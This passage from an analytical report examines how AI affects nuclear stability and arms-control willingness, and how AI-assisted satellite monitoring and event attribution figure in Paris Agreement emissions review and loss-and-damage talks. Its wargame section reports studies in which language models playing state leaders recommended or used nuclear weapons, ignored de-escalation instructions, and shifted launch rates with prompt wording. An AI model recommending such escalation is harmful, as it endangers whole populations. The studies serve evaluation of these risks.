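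Dashti proposes turning this into a procedure. The party offering the evidence first shows where it came from. An objector must then give a specific reason to doubt it, but need not prove it false, and the judges examine the evidence as closely as the objection warrants. States could write the same rule into a treaty's complaints procedure. A government could still reject a finding, but it would have to name a flaw that other members could check.

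## Simulations: AI, nuclear stability and the willingness to limit arms

A state that agrees to cap its nuclear missiles must believe enough of them would survive an attack. If AI weakens that belief, the state may refuse a treaty even when it trusts the monitoring and accepts the evidence.

Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or build up their forces. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, calls the first condition crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Both depend on second-strike forces, weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. A state that is sure of its second strike can wait when a warning is ambiguous, and it doesn't have to match every weapon its rival builds.

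The same weapon can help or harm stability depending on where a state puts it. During the Cold War, both superpowers fitted several warheads to a single missile. Such a missile is a tempting target in a silo, because an attacker can destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. A rival has no such reason to strike first if the missile is on a submarine that nobody can find, although it may still fear the extra warheads. States also protect missiles by mounting them on trucks and moving them around.

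### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI threatens nuclear missile launchers and submarines mainly by improving the search for them. A classifier can scan satellite images for launchers faster than human analysts can, and similar software can look for faint traces of a submarine in noisy sonar data.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. About 10 survive. If that chance rises to 99 percent, only about one survives, so a gain of nine percentage points cuts the surviving retaliatory force by nine-tenths. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives rises from less than 1 in 30,000 to 37 percent.

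Better searching alone may not raise the rival's success rate to 0.99. If the rival finds 95 percent of launchers and destroys 95 percent of those it finds, its success rate is about 0.90. Perfect searching would raise that only to 0.95, leaving five of every 100 launchers. To reach 0.99, the rival's weapons would also have to improve.

The defender can also respond by adding decoys. Suppose it adds 300 that the rival's software can't tell from real launchers. Even if the rival has located all 400 objects, its 200 warheads can attack only half of them, and about 50 launchers survive. The defender can also keep its launchers moving. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by then. A warhead that destroys trucks within three kilometres would cover about 2 percent of the area the truck could have reached. Roads limit where the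 truck can go, but the rival would still have to track it continuously and redirect its weapons in flight, or fire from much closer.

Errors may also be correlated, because one cause can hide many launchers at once. Suppose the rival's system destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, but heavy cloud or new camouflage cuts that to 0.09 the tenth time. The average probability is still 0.90 and the average number of survivors is still 10, but the actual number is usually about one and occasionally about 91. The attacker can't rehearse against the real force, so it can't be sure which result it will get. A cautious attacker will worry that 91 launchers will survive, and a cautious defender that only one will. AI tracking could therefore frighten the defender into building more missiles even if it doesn't make a first strike attractive.

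Governments keep their actual tracking rates secret, so these probabilities are only illustrative. In 2020 Chyba thought states could deploy persistent surveillance of mobile missiles within 20 years, but described American missile submarines as effectively invisible. A proposed method of finding submarines by detecting antineutrinos from their reactors would probably take longer to deploy.

### Decision time and hidden advances

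The loss of thinking time that Garcia warns about matters most to a state that doubts its second strike, because it can't risk absorbing an attack and investigating afterwards. But AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile arrives in 30 minutes and officers need 12 to confirm the warning, the leader has 18 left. Software that confirmed it in four minutes would leave 26. The leader gains this time only if officers trust the software enough not to repeat the check themselves. The software is also a target for hackers. Chyba points out that a state that discovers an intrusion into its warning or command systems may not be able to tell espionage from preparation for a first strike.

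Chyba notes that a government's advances in AI may stay unknown until it uses them, and perhaps even afterwards. By contrast, a state can't develop a credible missile defence without tests that others can watch. Rivals who assume the worst about its AI may become more willing to use nuclear weapons early, even if the lead they fear doesn't exist.

### Early wargames with language models

Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which AI advised both sides, so researchers have simulated such crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

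GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of actions. For GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, they made up about 7 percent. Every model built up its armed forces in every scenario, even though nations could disarm and would gain political stability in the game by doing so.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. All faced the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and nuclear weapons were not an option. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4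 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

The models did not reliably follow instructions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Prompts had a larger effect in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model from Mistral. Prompting the model to reason privately about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure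 whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, and they gave every nation in a run the same calming prompt, although a state in a real crisis could not choose its rival's prompt.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested what happens when models with different tendencies meet. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

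At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the game escalated its already extreme choice.

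GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because half of those eight games also involved a threat to the state's survival. In one of those scenarios, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mineral deposits, which had a deadline and no threat to the state's survival.

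The rules also encouraged escalation. A player lost territory by being less aggressive than its opponent, and a threat against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. These rules make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but they don't fully explain it. Models chose to return to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, and the smallest concession would have lost them barely more territory.

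Nuclear use was much rarer in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to choose a state's next step from a fixed list. The study used different versions of 151 scenarios and ran each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

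These figures overstate the difference between the two studies, because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models and the rules. Jensen and colleagues' models made a single recommendation and were not trying to win a game.

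The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or attacks 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

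Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch against an opponent that could not retaliate. Five launched in most runs regardless of language. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched when it was already winning and did not need to. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Instruction about reasoning | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
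|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| Reason in English | 93% | 80% |
| Reason in Japanese | 37% | 7% |

Telling the model to reason in English, when the prompt was already in English, more than doubled its launch rate. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, said that the leadership expected to win, and guaranteed victory if the model launched. The experiment shows how easily wording can change a recommendation, but it can't test deterrence because the opponent had no means of deterring a launch.

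### From a wargame to nuclear command

A president in a real crisis would fear the destruction of cities, hear from advisers who disagree, and perhaps call the other side. Even the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study knew that nobody would die. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so they can't say whether officials would have been more cautious or consistent than the models. None of these experiments measured whether a leader would follow a model's advice.

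The games also used commercial language models with prompts that researchers wrote. A defence ministry would add its own instructions, secret documents and software, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but a language model that summarises intelligence could still influence a decision. An early-warning system might instead use a classifier that reads radar or satellite data. The main danger there is a false alarm or a missed attack, and none of these games measured how often either would happen.

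### Whether fear leads states to refuse limits or seek them

A state might reject a treaty because it fears that too few of its launchers would survive an attack. If a rival can destroy each launcher with a probability of 0.90, a state that wants 10 to survive on average needs 100. If the probability rises to 0.99, it needs 1,000, and a cap of 100 that once seemed safe would leave it with one. The state would also have more reason to refuse inspections because of the transparency-security trade-off.

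Chyba describes a similar fear about missile defence. China might worry that the United States could destroy most of China's long-range missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. Coe and Vaynman's history of Iraq also supports the link between insecurity and secrecy, though it didn't involve AI. There is much less evidence that fear of AI has already made a nuclear power refuse arms limits. New START expired without a successor, but Perry World House attributed this mainly to the war in Ukraine and China's buildup.

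The simulations offer only weak support for the link. The steady military buildup in Rivera and colleagues' game fits it, but the nations in that game had no arms treaty to accept or refuse. Jensen and colleagues asked models whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM, the model that recommended nuclear threats most often, declined 72 percent of the time, and ERNIE, which recommended them least, cooperated 59 percent of the time. But Gemini, the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, declined 69 percent of the time. Restraint in a crisis and willingness to sign a treaty may therefore be separate tendencies, at least in language models.

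The choice between cooperating and refusing was also too narrow. When the researchers repeated some of these questions and allowed other responses, the models proposed an alternative in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 alternatives were forms of conditional cooperation. A state that fears for its deterrent might also set conditions, for example by accepting a cap on launchers only if its rival limited the weapons that could destroy them.

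Shared fear can make such a bargain attractive. Suppose two states each have 100 launchers, and each state has a 0.99 probability of destroying any given launcher of the other's. An agreement that reduced this probability to 0.90 would leave each state with an average of 10 surviving launchers, the same number it would have if it built 900 more. Both would save the large cost of building them, and neither would have to fire early for fear of losing everything.

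Garcia reports that 165 states voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI in November 2024 and only two voted against it. The vote suggests that many governments want restraint, but it is weak evidence that states would limit their nuclear arsenals, because most of those that voted have no nuclear weapons and the resolution did not require anyone to give up a weapon.

Openness can also reduce fear. Chyba argues that New START's monitoring supported crisis stability by reassuring each side that the other had no secret advantage. Even unenforceable promises helped in an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). Two copies of a language model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and each did best by attacking while the other did nothing. Across four models, 65 percent of 80 games ended in war. That fell to 42.5 percent when the players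 could send each other public messages. Every game ended in war when the players could not communicate and knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Chupilkin cautions against applying the results directly to states, but they fit the theory that cooperation is easier to sustain when neither side knows which round will be the last.

An agreement to limit tracking software would be hard to verify, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. States could more easily count the satellites, aircraft and missiles that a first strike would need. Chyba doubts that verified treaties can control technologies as general as AI, and recommends that rivals at least discuss how a crisis might turn nuclear. Such talks require little trust. Both states would have to feel exposed before they agreed to limit tracking, because a state that could find its rival's missiles while its own stayed hidden would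 give up an advantage and get little in return.

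## Systems in use: measuring emissions under the Paris Agreement

Emissions are relatively safe to monitor, because a country gives away much less by letting outsiders count its power stations than by letting them count its missile launchers. Several systems already use AI to monitor emissions.

### What countries report and who checks it

The agreement's Enhanced Transparency Framework requires countries to file a biennial transparency report, though the least developed countries and small island states can decide for themselves when to report. Each report contains an inventory of the greenhouse gases the country emitted and removed, and describes the country's progress towards its nationally determined contribution, the pledge it chose for itself. Rich countries must also report the money and technology they have provided to others. Statisticians calculate most of an inventory by multiplying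 recorded activity, such as fuel sold or cattle kept, by standard emissions factors.

A team of experts then checks the report against the agreed guidelines. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* counted 50 such reviews in 2024 and 2025, involving more than 300 experts. Reviewers can point out gaps and suggest better methods, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is adequate. Finally, the country presents its progress at a United Nations session and answers questions from other governments. *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) describes the questions as non-confrontational. In June 2026, for example, governments asked Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom what they would do to reach their 2030 targets.

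The Paris Agreement requires the reporting and review of emissions to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty. Negotiators accepted that condition partly to get every large emitter to report under common rules, which the Kyoto Protocol had not done. Another argument for the condition is that governments compile their own figures, so a penalty for high emissions would give them a reason to underreport. The drawback is that a country that misses its target faces little more than questions.

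A compliance committee follows up on missing pledges and reports. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over late submissions and sent letters and reminders, according to *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). Between October 2025 and March 2026, governments submitted 75 new pledges and 13 overdue mandatory reports. The letters may have helped, but the annual climate summit in the same months also gave governments a reason to publish pledges.

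The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 COP31 summit in Antalya, gives the latest count of first reports, listing 140, along with 112 expert reviews and 80 countries that had gone through peer questioning. Negotiators never adopted the draft, as the UN climate chief confirmed in Stiell (2026), *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round a solid start but finds that the public stage drew much less attention from governments and civil society than its designers had hoped.

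Countries' second transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. Colombia was the first to file, on 8 August, according to the UNFCCC's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026). The European Commission published the European Union's report on 19 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Segundo informe bienal de transparencia de la Unión Europea* (2026). The UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* shows that 38 parties, most of them industrialised, had filed the inventory part by 20 May. China, India, Russia and Brazil were not among them. Some countries will probably be late, because in July 2026, eighteen months after the first-round deadline, 14 still owed mandatory documents from that round.

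### From a satellite picture to a national total

Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, companies and non-profit organisations, estimates emissions without waiting for governments. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, describe how it selects the best existing data for each type of source and fills the gaps with its own estimates. These approximate two equations:

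- activity = capacity × capacity factor
- emissions = activity × emissions factor

A facility's capacity is the most it could produce, and its capacity factor is the share of that maximum it actually produces. For a power plant, the capacity usually comes from a database and the emissions factor from published tables for the fuel and technology. AI is most useful for estimating the capacity factor. At plants with suitable cooling towers or smokestacks, software searches satellite images for plumes of water vapour. Its developers trained it on plants in the United States, Europe and Australia whose power output was known.

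Suppose a coal plant has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and runs either at full power or not at all. In a 30-day month it could generate 720,000 megawatt-hours. Satellites get 20 clear views of it, and the software finds a plume in 12 of them, so the capacity factor is 0.60 and the plant generated about 432,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emitted about 410,000 tonnes. The table shows how the estimate would change if the plant really emitted 410,000 tonnes but one of the inputs were wrong.

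| Source of error | Input used | Estimated emissions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 410,000 tonnes | – |
| By chance, the clear views catch the plant running less often | 10 plumes in 20 views | 342,000 tonnes | −17% |
| Hot, dry air hides a quarter of the plumes | 9 plumes in 20 views | 308,000 tonnes | −25% |
| The database still lists a unit that has closed | 1,200 megawatts | 492,000 tonnes | +20% |
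| The tables assume cleaner coal than the plant burns | 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 367,000 tonnes | −11% |

To get a national total, Climate TRACE adds up emissions from every plant and then every other sector. Chance errors mostly cancel out in the sum. With 20 views, the typical chance error is about 18 percent for this plant but about 2 percent for 100 similar plants together. An error in the emissions factor for the whole country's coal does not cancel out, and neither does an error of timing. The main public imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning, so a plant that runs mostly in the evening will look idle.

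A constant error distorts the trend less than the total. If the emissions factor is 10 percent too low in both years being compared, a real 5 percent fall still shows up as a 5 percent fall. Estimates like these are therefore often better evidence of whether emissions are falling than of how large they are. But the trend can also be wrong if the method misses a change, such as a switch to dirtier coal.

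Lancellotti and colleagues report that Climate TRACE's monthly estimates for individual facilities cover 74 percent of the world's human-caused emissions. Not all of these estimates are satellite measurements. For some sectors, Climate TRACE divides a national or regional figure among the known facilities, and some of those figures originally came from government or company reports. Such an estimate can show where emissions probably come from, but it is not an independent check on a government that supplied the original figure.

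Climate TRACE can validate its estimates directly only where someone has measured emissions on the ground. Elsewhere, it checks a single component, such as power generation, or compares its totals with other datasets that may share its errors. Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their combined estimates are more accurate than any one dataset. They give each estimate a confidence rating and provide numerical uncertainty on request. They also cite a finding that Climate TRACE put several companies' emissions at more than three times what the companies had disclosed. A gap that large is worth investigating, but it doesn't show whose figures are wrong.

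The clearest improvements are in speed and coverage. Climate TRACE publishes with a two-month lag, and it covers countries such as Iran and Algeria, whose latest official submissions at the time of the study dated from 2000. The detection-lag condition suggests that such a large cut in delay could make some agreements enforceable. It has less effect under the Paris Agreement, because governments have not agreed to respond to what they detect.

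### Methane leaks and the replies to them

Analysts usually estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the activity that causes them, because the air already contains so much of the gas that new emissions are hard to detect. Even a large coal plant typically raises the concentration in the column of air above it by less than 1 percent, although satellites have detected plumes from some of the biggest plants. Methane is much scarcer in the air and absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so a big leak stands out in images from satellites that measure those wavelengths. A classifier can search thousands of these images for plumes and pass the likely ones to a human analyst.

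Even then, the satellite measures an amount of gas, not a rate of emission. Suppose a plume two kilometres long contains 1,000 kilograms more methane than normal air, and the wind speed is four metres a second. The wind takes 500 seconds to cross the plume, so the source is releasing about two kilograms a second, or 7.2 tonnes an hour. If the wind speed was actually three metres a second, the rate was only 5.4 tonnes an hour. The operator may dispute the rate, but will find it hard to deny the leak.

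The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites, AI and human analysts to find large methane plumes and notify the governments and companies responsible. It had issued more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) puts the latest response rate at 13 percent, up from about 1 percent in 2024. Ten countries respond to at least 80 percent of their alerts, the rate UNEP aims to reach for major leaks worldwide by 2030.

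A response to an alert does not necessarily mean that the leak was fixed. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reported that UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026, including five in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico added since June. Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would not give a repair rate, because one leaking site can set off many alerts. UNEP equates the five new cases, at 125,000 tonnes of methane, with the annual emissions of nearly 2.5 million cars, and all its cases with those of 26 million cars. The same ratio implies a total of about 1.3 million tonnes. People release roughly 350 million tonnes of methane a year, so even if the whole saving recurred every year, it would be less than half a percent of that.

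UNEP's figure also doesn't show how many of these leaks would have been fixed anyway. Operators can sell the gas they stop losing, and some leaks end when maintenance finishes. To estimate the effect of the alerts, researchers could compare how long similar leaks last when operators are alerted promptly and when the alert is delayed, though deliberately delaying an alert would be hard to justify.

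Methane also escapes through many small leaks. MethaneSAT, which the Environmental Defense Fund launched in March 2024 with support from New Zealand's government, was designed to measure total emissions from oil and gas regions, including the small leaks that other satellites miss. Its operators lost contact with it in June 2025, little more than a year into a planned five-year mission. Its data remain useful, and other satellites still find large plumes, but the loss removed an instrument that could have checked companies' totals as well as their worst leaks.

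Companies have not filled that gap with their own measurements. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (October 2026) reported UNEP's finding that more than half of the world's oil and gas production lacks credible measurements of methane emissions.

### Whether outside estimates have changed official decisions

There are few clear cases of outside estimates changing a national inventory, and the best-known ones involved little or no AI. In the United Kingdom, air-monitoring stations detected much less of the refrigerant HFC-134a than the official inventory implied. The inventory's compilers then revised their assumptions about car air conditioners. The correction lowered the country's reported emissions, which made it easier for the government to accept than one that raised them would have been.

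Expert reviews leave little room for outside estimates, because reviewers examine the information that the country submitted. They can consider atmospheric measurements if the country includes them in its own quality checks, as Britain does. Governments can raise outside estimates more freely in the peer sessions. If Climate TRACE's estimate for a country's steel industry were twice the official figure, for example, another government could ask why. But attendance is low and questions are polite, so this puts little pressure on countries.

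Turkmenistan is the most plausible example of satellite images leading a country to change its climate pledges. It joined the Global Methane Pledge in December 2023, after satellite companies and newspapers publicised its enormous methane leaks. Foreign diplomats had also been pressing it to act, so it is hard to say how much the images contributed. The pledge is also voluntary, and joining it does not guarantee that the leaks will be repaired.

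The European Union's carbon border levy charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. It relies on data that producers report and accredited auditors check, with default values where data are missing, and does not use Climate TRACE's estimates. The Union's 2024 methane regulation gives satellites a bigger role by providing for a public monitoring tool and rapid alerts about very large leaks in countries that export fuel to Europe. Exporters could therefore come to care about these alerts because they might lose sales, which no Paris review can threaten.

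The Super Emitter Program, a United States rule, linked detection to a legal duty most directly. Certified outside groups could report very large leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and operators then had to investigate. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reported in October 2026 that the EPA would propose rescinding the programme. Without it, American operators would have less reason to act on leaks, although the satellites would detect just as many.

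Better measurement can also make a country's reported emissions rise when its actual emissions haven't. Suppose a country reports emissions of 100 units, and a new survey finds another 20 that it had always missed. If it then cuts 10 units, its inventory shows a rise from 100 to 110, although its emissions fell from 120 to 110. The reporting rules expect it to recalculate the earlier year so that the comparison is fair, but a minister may still worry about the headline. This is another reason for review to be non-punitive, because a government that expects blame for a correction will put off making it.

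### Objections to outside monitoring

Some governments see outside checks as a threat to their sovereignty. At COP31, rich countries wanted voluntary reporting on whether finance flows fit the Paris goals, but developing countries blocked the idea as a breach of safeguards such as national sovereignty, according to *Only a procedural decision adopted on Article 2.1(c) of Paris Agreement* (Palmuu, 2026). That dispute concerned money, and countries have already agreed to report emissions, but it suggests how they might react to a proposal to use satellite estimates in formal reviews. Supporters can reply that satellites need no access to anyone's territory, and that the estimates help countries that cannot afford a large statistics office. Both points are true, but governments welcome free data more when it is offered as help than when it is used to check them. They would find an estimate easier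 to accept if they could see and correct it before reviewers used it.

Trade makes the suspicion worse. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that developing countries have complained that the carbon border levy is a unilateral trade measure. If importing countries started using outside estimates to set such charges, exporters would have a financial reason to attack even accurate ones.

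Governments and scientists can also disagree about what to count. Many governments credit themselves with the carbon absorbed by all the forests they call managed, while global models attribute much of that absorption to nature. The difference amounts to several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide, and it can arise even when every government reports honestly. More accurate satellites can't remove it, because it comes from different definitions. Researchers can convert one set of figures to the other's definition before comparing them, but negotiators would still have to agree on which definition to use for a target.

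Private control of the data worries even people who favour monitoring. Climate TRACE depends on donors, MethaneSAT belonged to an advocacy group, and Bloomberg Philanthropies is paying for part of UNEP's effort to expand its methane alerts. A donor can lose interest, and a company can restrict its images or sell them only to some customers. Climate TRACE publishes its estimates and methods free of charge, so critics can check them for hidden bias, but this gives less protection against a loss of funding. Governments could reduce the funding risk by paying for several independent instruments. The failed Antalya draft included a statement of concern about the future of long-term satellite and ground records.

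Coverage is also weakest where emissions are spread thinly. Lancellotti and colleagues note that dairy farms and rice fields fall below the detection limits of some greenhouse gas satellites. Agriculture releases more methane than the energy industry, so a system that responds only to visible plumes will put most of its pressure on oil, gas, coal and landfills. That may be reasonable for now, because many of those leaks are cheap to fix. But a country with large herds and no oil wells could trigger few alerts while emitting a lot of methane.

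### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the underlying climate convention and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. These decisions came from domestic politics and would have happened without AI.

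The United States, which emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, filed its first transparency report in December 2024, under the Biden administration. In April 2025 it did not submit its annual emissions inventory, although officials had prepared it, and the Environmental Defense Fund had to obtain it through a freedom of information request. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending most emissions reporting by large facilities. The United States will not file a second transparency report, and as of May 2026 the UNFCCC's table of second reports has no row for it.

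Outside estimates can replace some of this, but they also depend on American data. Climate TRACE trained its road transport models on American traffic counters and its power plant models partly on American generation records. If agencies stopped publishing these measurements, developers could still run the models but could no longer test them against new conditions in one of the best-measured countries. Space data are also at risk, because the administration proposed in 2025 to end NASA's two Orbiting Carbon Observatory missions, which measure carbon dioxide.

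Other countries have not followed the United States out of the agreement. The compliance committee's figures for July 2026 imply that 194 parties remained, all with a pledge in force, and by 18 November, 167 had submitted new ones. But staying in requires little of them, and an agreement that required deep cuts would be more likely to attract only a small coalition of the kind Barrett describes. Other governments can still look up Climate TRACE's monthly estimates of American emissions, but they can no longer use the Paris peer sessions to ask what Washington plans to do about those emissions.

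## Systems in use: linking extreme weather to warming in loss and damage talks

Emissions estimates show who is emitting greenhouse gases, but a government seeking help after a flood has to show what warming did to its country. Event attribution estimates how far climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a particular weather event. Negotiators call the harm caused by climate change "loss and damage", and in 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for it.

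### How scientists attribute an event

Scientists first define the event, for example as at least 300 millimetres of rain in five days over one river basin. They then use weather records, climate models or both to estimate the yearly probability of such an event in today's climate (p₁) and in a climate without human-caused warming (p₀). Finally, they compare the two:

- probability ratio = p₁/p₀
- attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁

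If the probability is 0.10 today and would be 0.01 without warming, the probability ratio is 10 and the attributable fraction is 0.9.

Over a century, today's climate would produce about ten such events and the cooler one about one, so warming accounts for roughly nine of the ten. This doesn't mean that warming caused 90 percent of the damage from a particular storm, which might have done some of that harm anyway. Suppose a storm dropped 300 millimetres of rain and caused $100 million of damage, but in a cooler climate would have dropped 270 millimetres and caused $70 million. Warming then accounts for $30 million, or 30 percent, of the damage. The total also depends on how many people live on the flood plain and whether the dykes hold.

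A second approach, storyline attribution, holds the weather pattern fixed and estimates how much hotter or wetter warming made the event. It leaves out any effect of warming on how often the pattern occurs. The two approaches can give results that seem to conflict. One estimate gives an 80 percent probability that climate change was responsible for western Russia's record July heat in 2010, while a storyline estimate attributes only 1.5 to 2.2°C of that summer's heatwave to warming. Both can be right, because a small addition can push an already hot month past the record.

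### What machine learning adds

Storyline studies usually require new runs of a physical climate model, which take a lot of computing. Trok, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning–based extreme event attribution*, used neural networks instead. They trained each network on climate model simulations of 1850 to 2100 to predict a region's daily maximum temperature from the date, the global mean temperature, and maps of pressure patterns and soil moisture. They then fed in the real maps from a heatwave and changed only the global mean temperature.

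For a heatwave in south-central North America in June 2023, the networks predicted an average of 36.19°C, and the actual average was 36.13°C. They estimated that warming since 1850 had added 1.18 to 1.42°C. Their typical daily error on real weather data was 1.3 to 1.6°C, about as large as the effect they were measuring. That error matters less than its size suggests, because the estimate is the difference between predictions with and without that warming, and an error in reading the weather pattern affects both and mostly cancels out. An error in the link between global and local warming, which the networks take from the climate models, would not cancel out.

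The method is weaker at estimating how much warming changed the probability of a heatwave. With warming removed, the networks predicted no periods as hot as the 2023 heatwave in 45 summers of weather, which would make the probability ratio infinite. Trok and colleagues attribute this to the short record and urge caution with such ratios.

In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) built an emulator, a fast imitation of a climate model, that generates the whole range of temperatures a weather pattern could produce. They tested it against physical simulations of the same weather in a pre-industrial climate. They estimate that the pattern behind Europe's 2003 heatwave would bring 30.3°C in 2028, up from 29.3°C, with a probability ratio of 2.1. That ratio assumes the weather pattern occurs, so it isn't comparable with the 10 in the example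 above.

AI weather models can make attribution even faster. *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events to human-made climate* (2024) describes subtracting the estimated warming from the conditions observed before an event and running the forecast again. These models run in minutes on one graphics processor, so scientists could publish an estimate of warming's effect before the storm arrives.

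### Events beyond the record

Governments most want attribution for disasters unlike anything on record, but these are the hardest cases for a model that learns from the past. In June 2021 a heatwave brought the Pacific Northwest its hottest four days since at least 1979. Trok and colleagues' networks predicted temperatures 4.3 to 7.2°C too low, and one ranked the heatwave only 60th. The researchers advise against using them for that heatwave.

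AI weather forecasts have had similar trouble. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that physics-based models still did better on record-breaking events. AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. But much of that evidence comes from models that issue a single forecast. If 38°C and 44°C are equally likely, a model trained to minimise its squared error will predict 41°C. If the existing record is 42°C, the model will not forecast a new one, even though there is an even chance of it.

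Newer models avoid this by producing many forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these newer models with the leading European physics-based system over land in 2022. At least 39 percent of record temperatures exceeded all of the European system's forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2. Statistical correction cut the European system's misses to about the same level, but the AI models still scored better overall on extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further past the old record, but the advantage on wind shrank.

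These results remove one reason to doubt AI models, but they don't show that the models can correctly attribute extreme weather to warming. A forecaster can check a prediction against the weather a few days later, but nobody can observe the same week in a world without warming.

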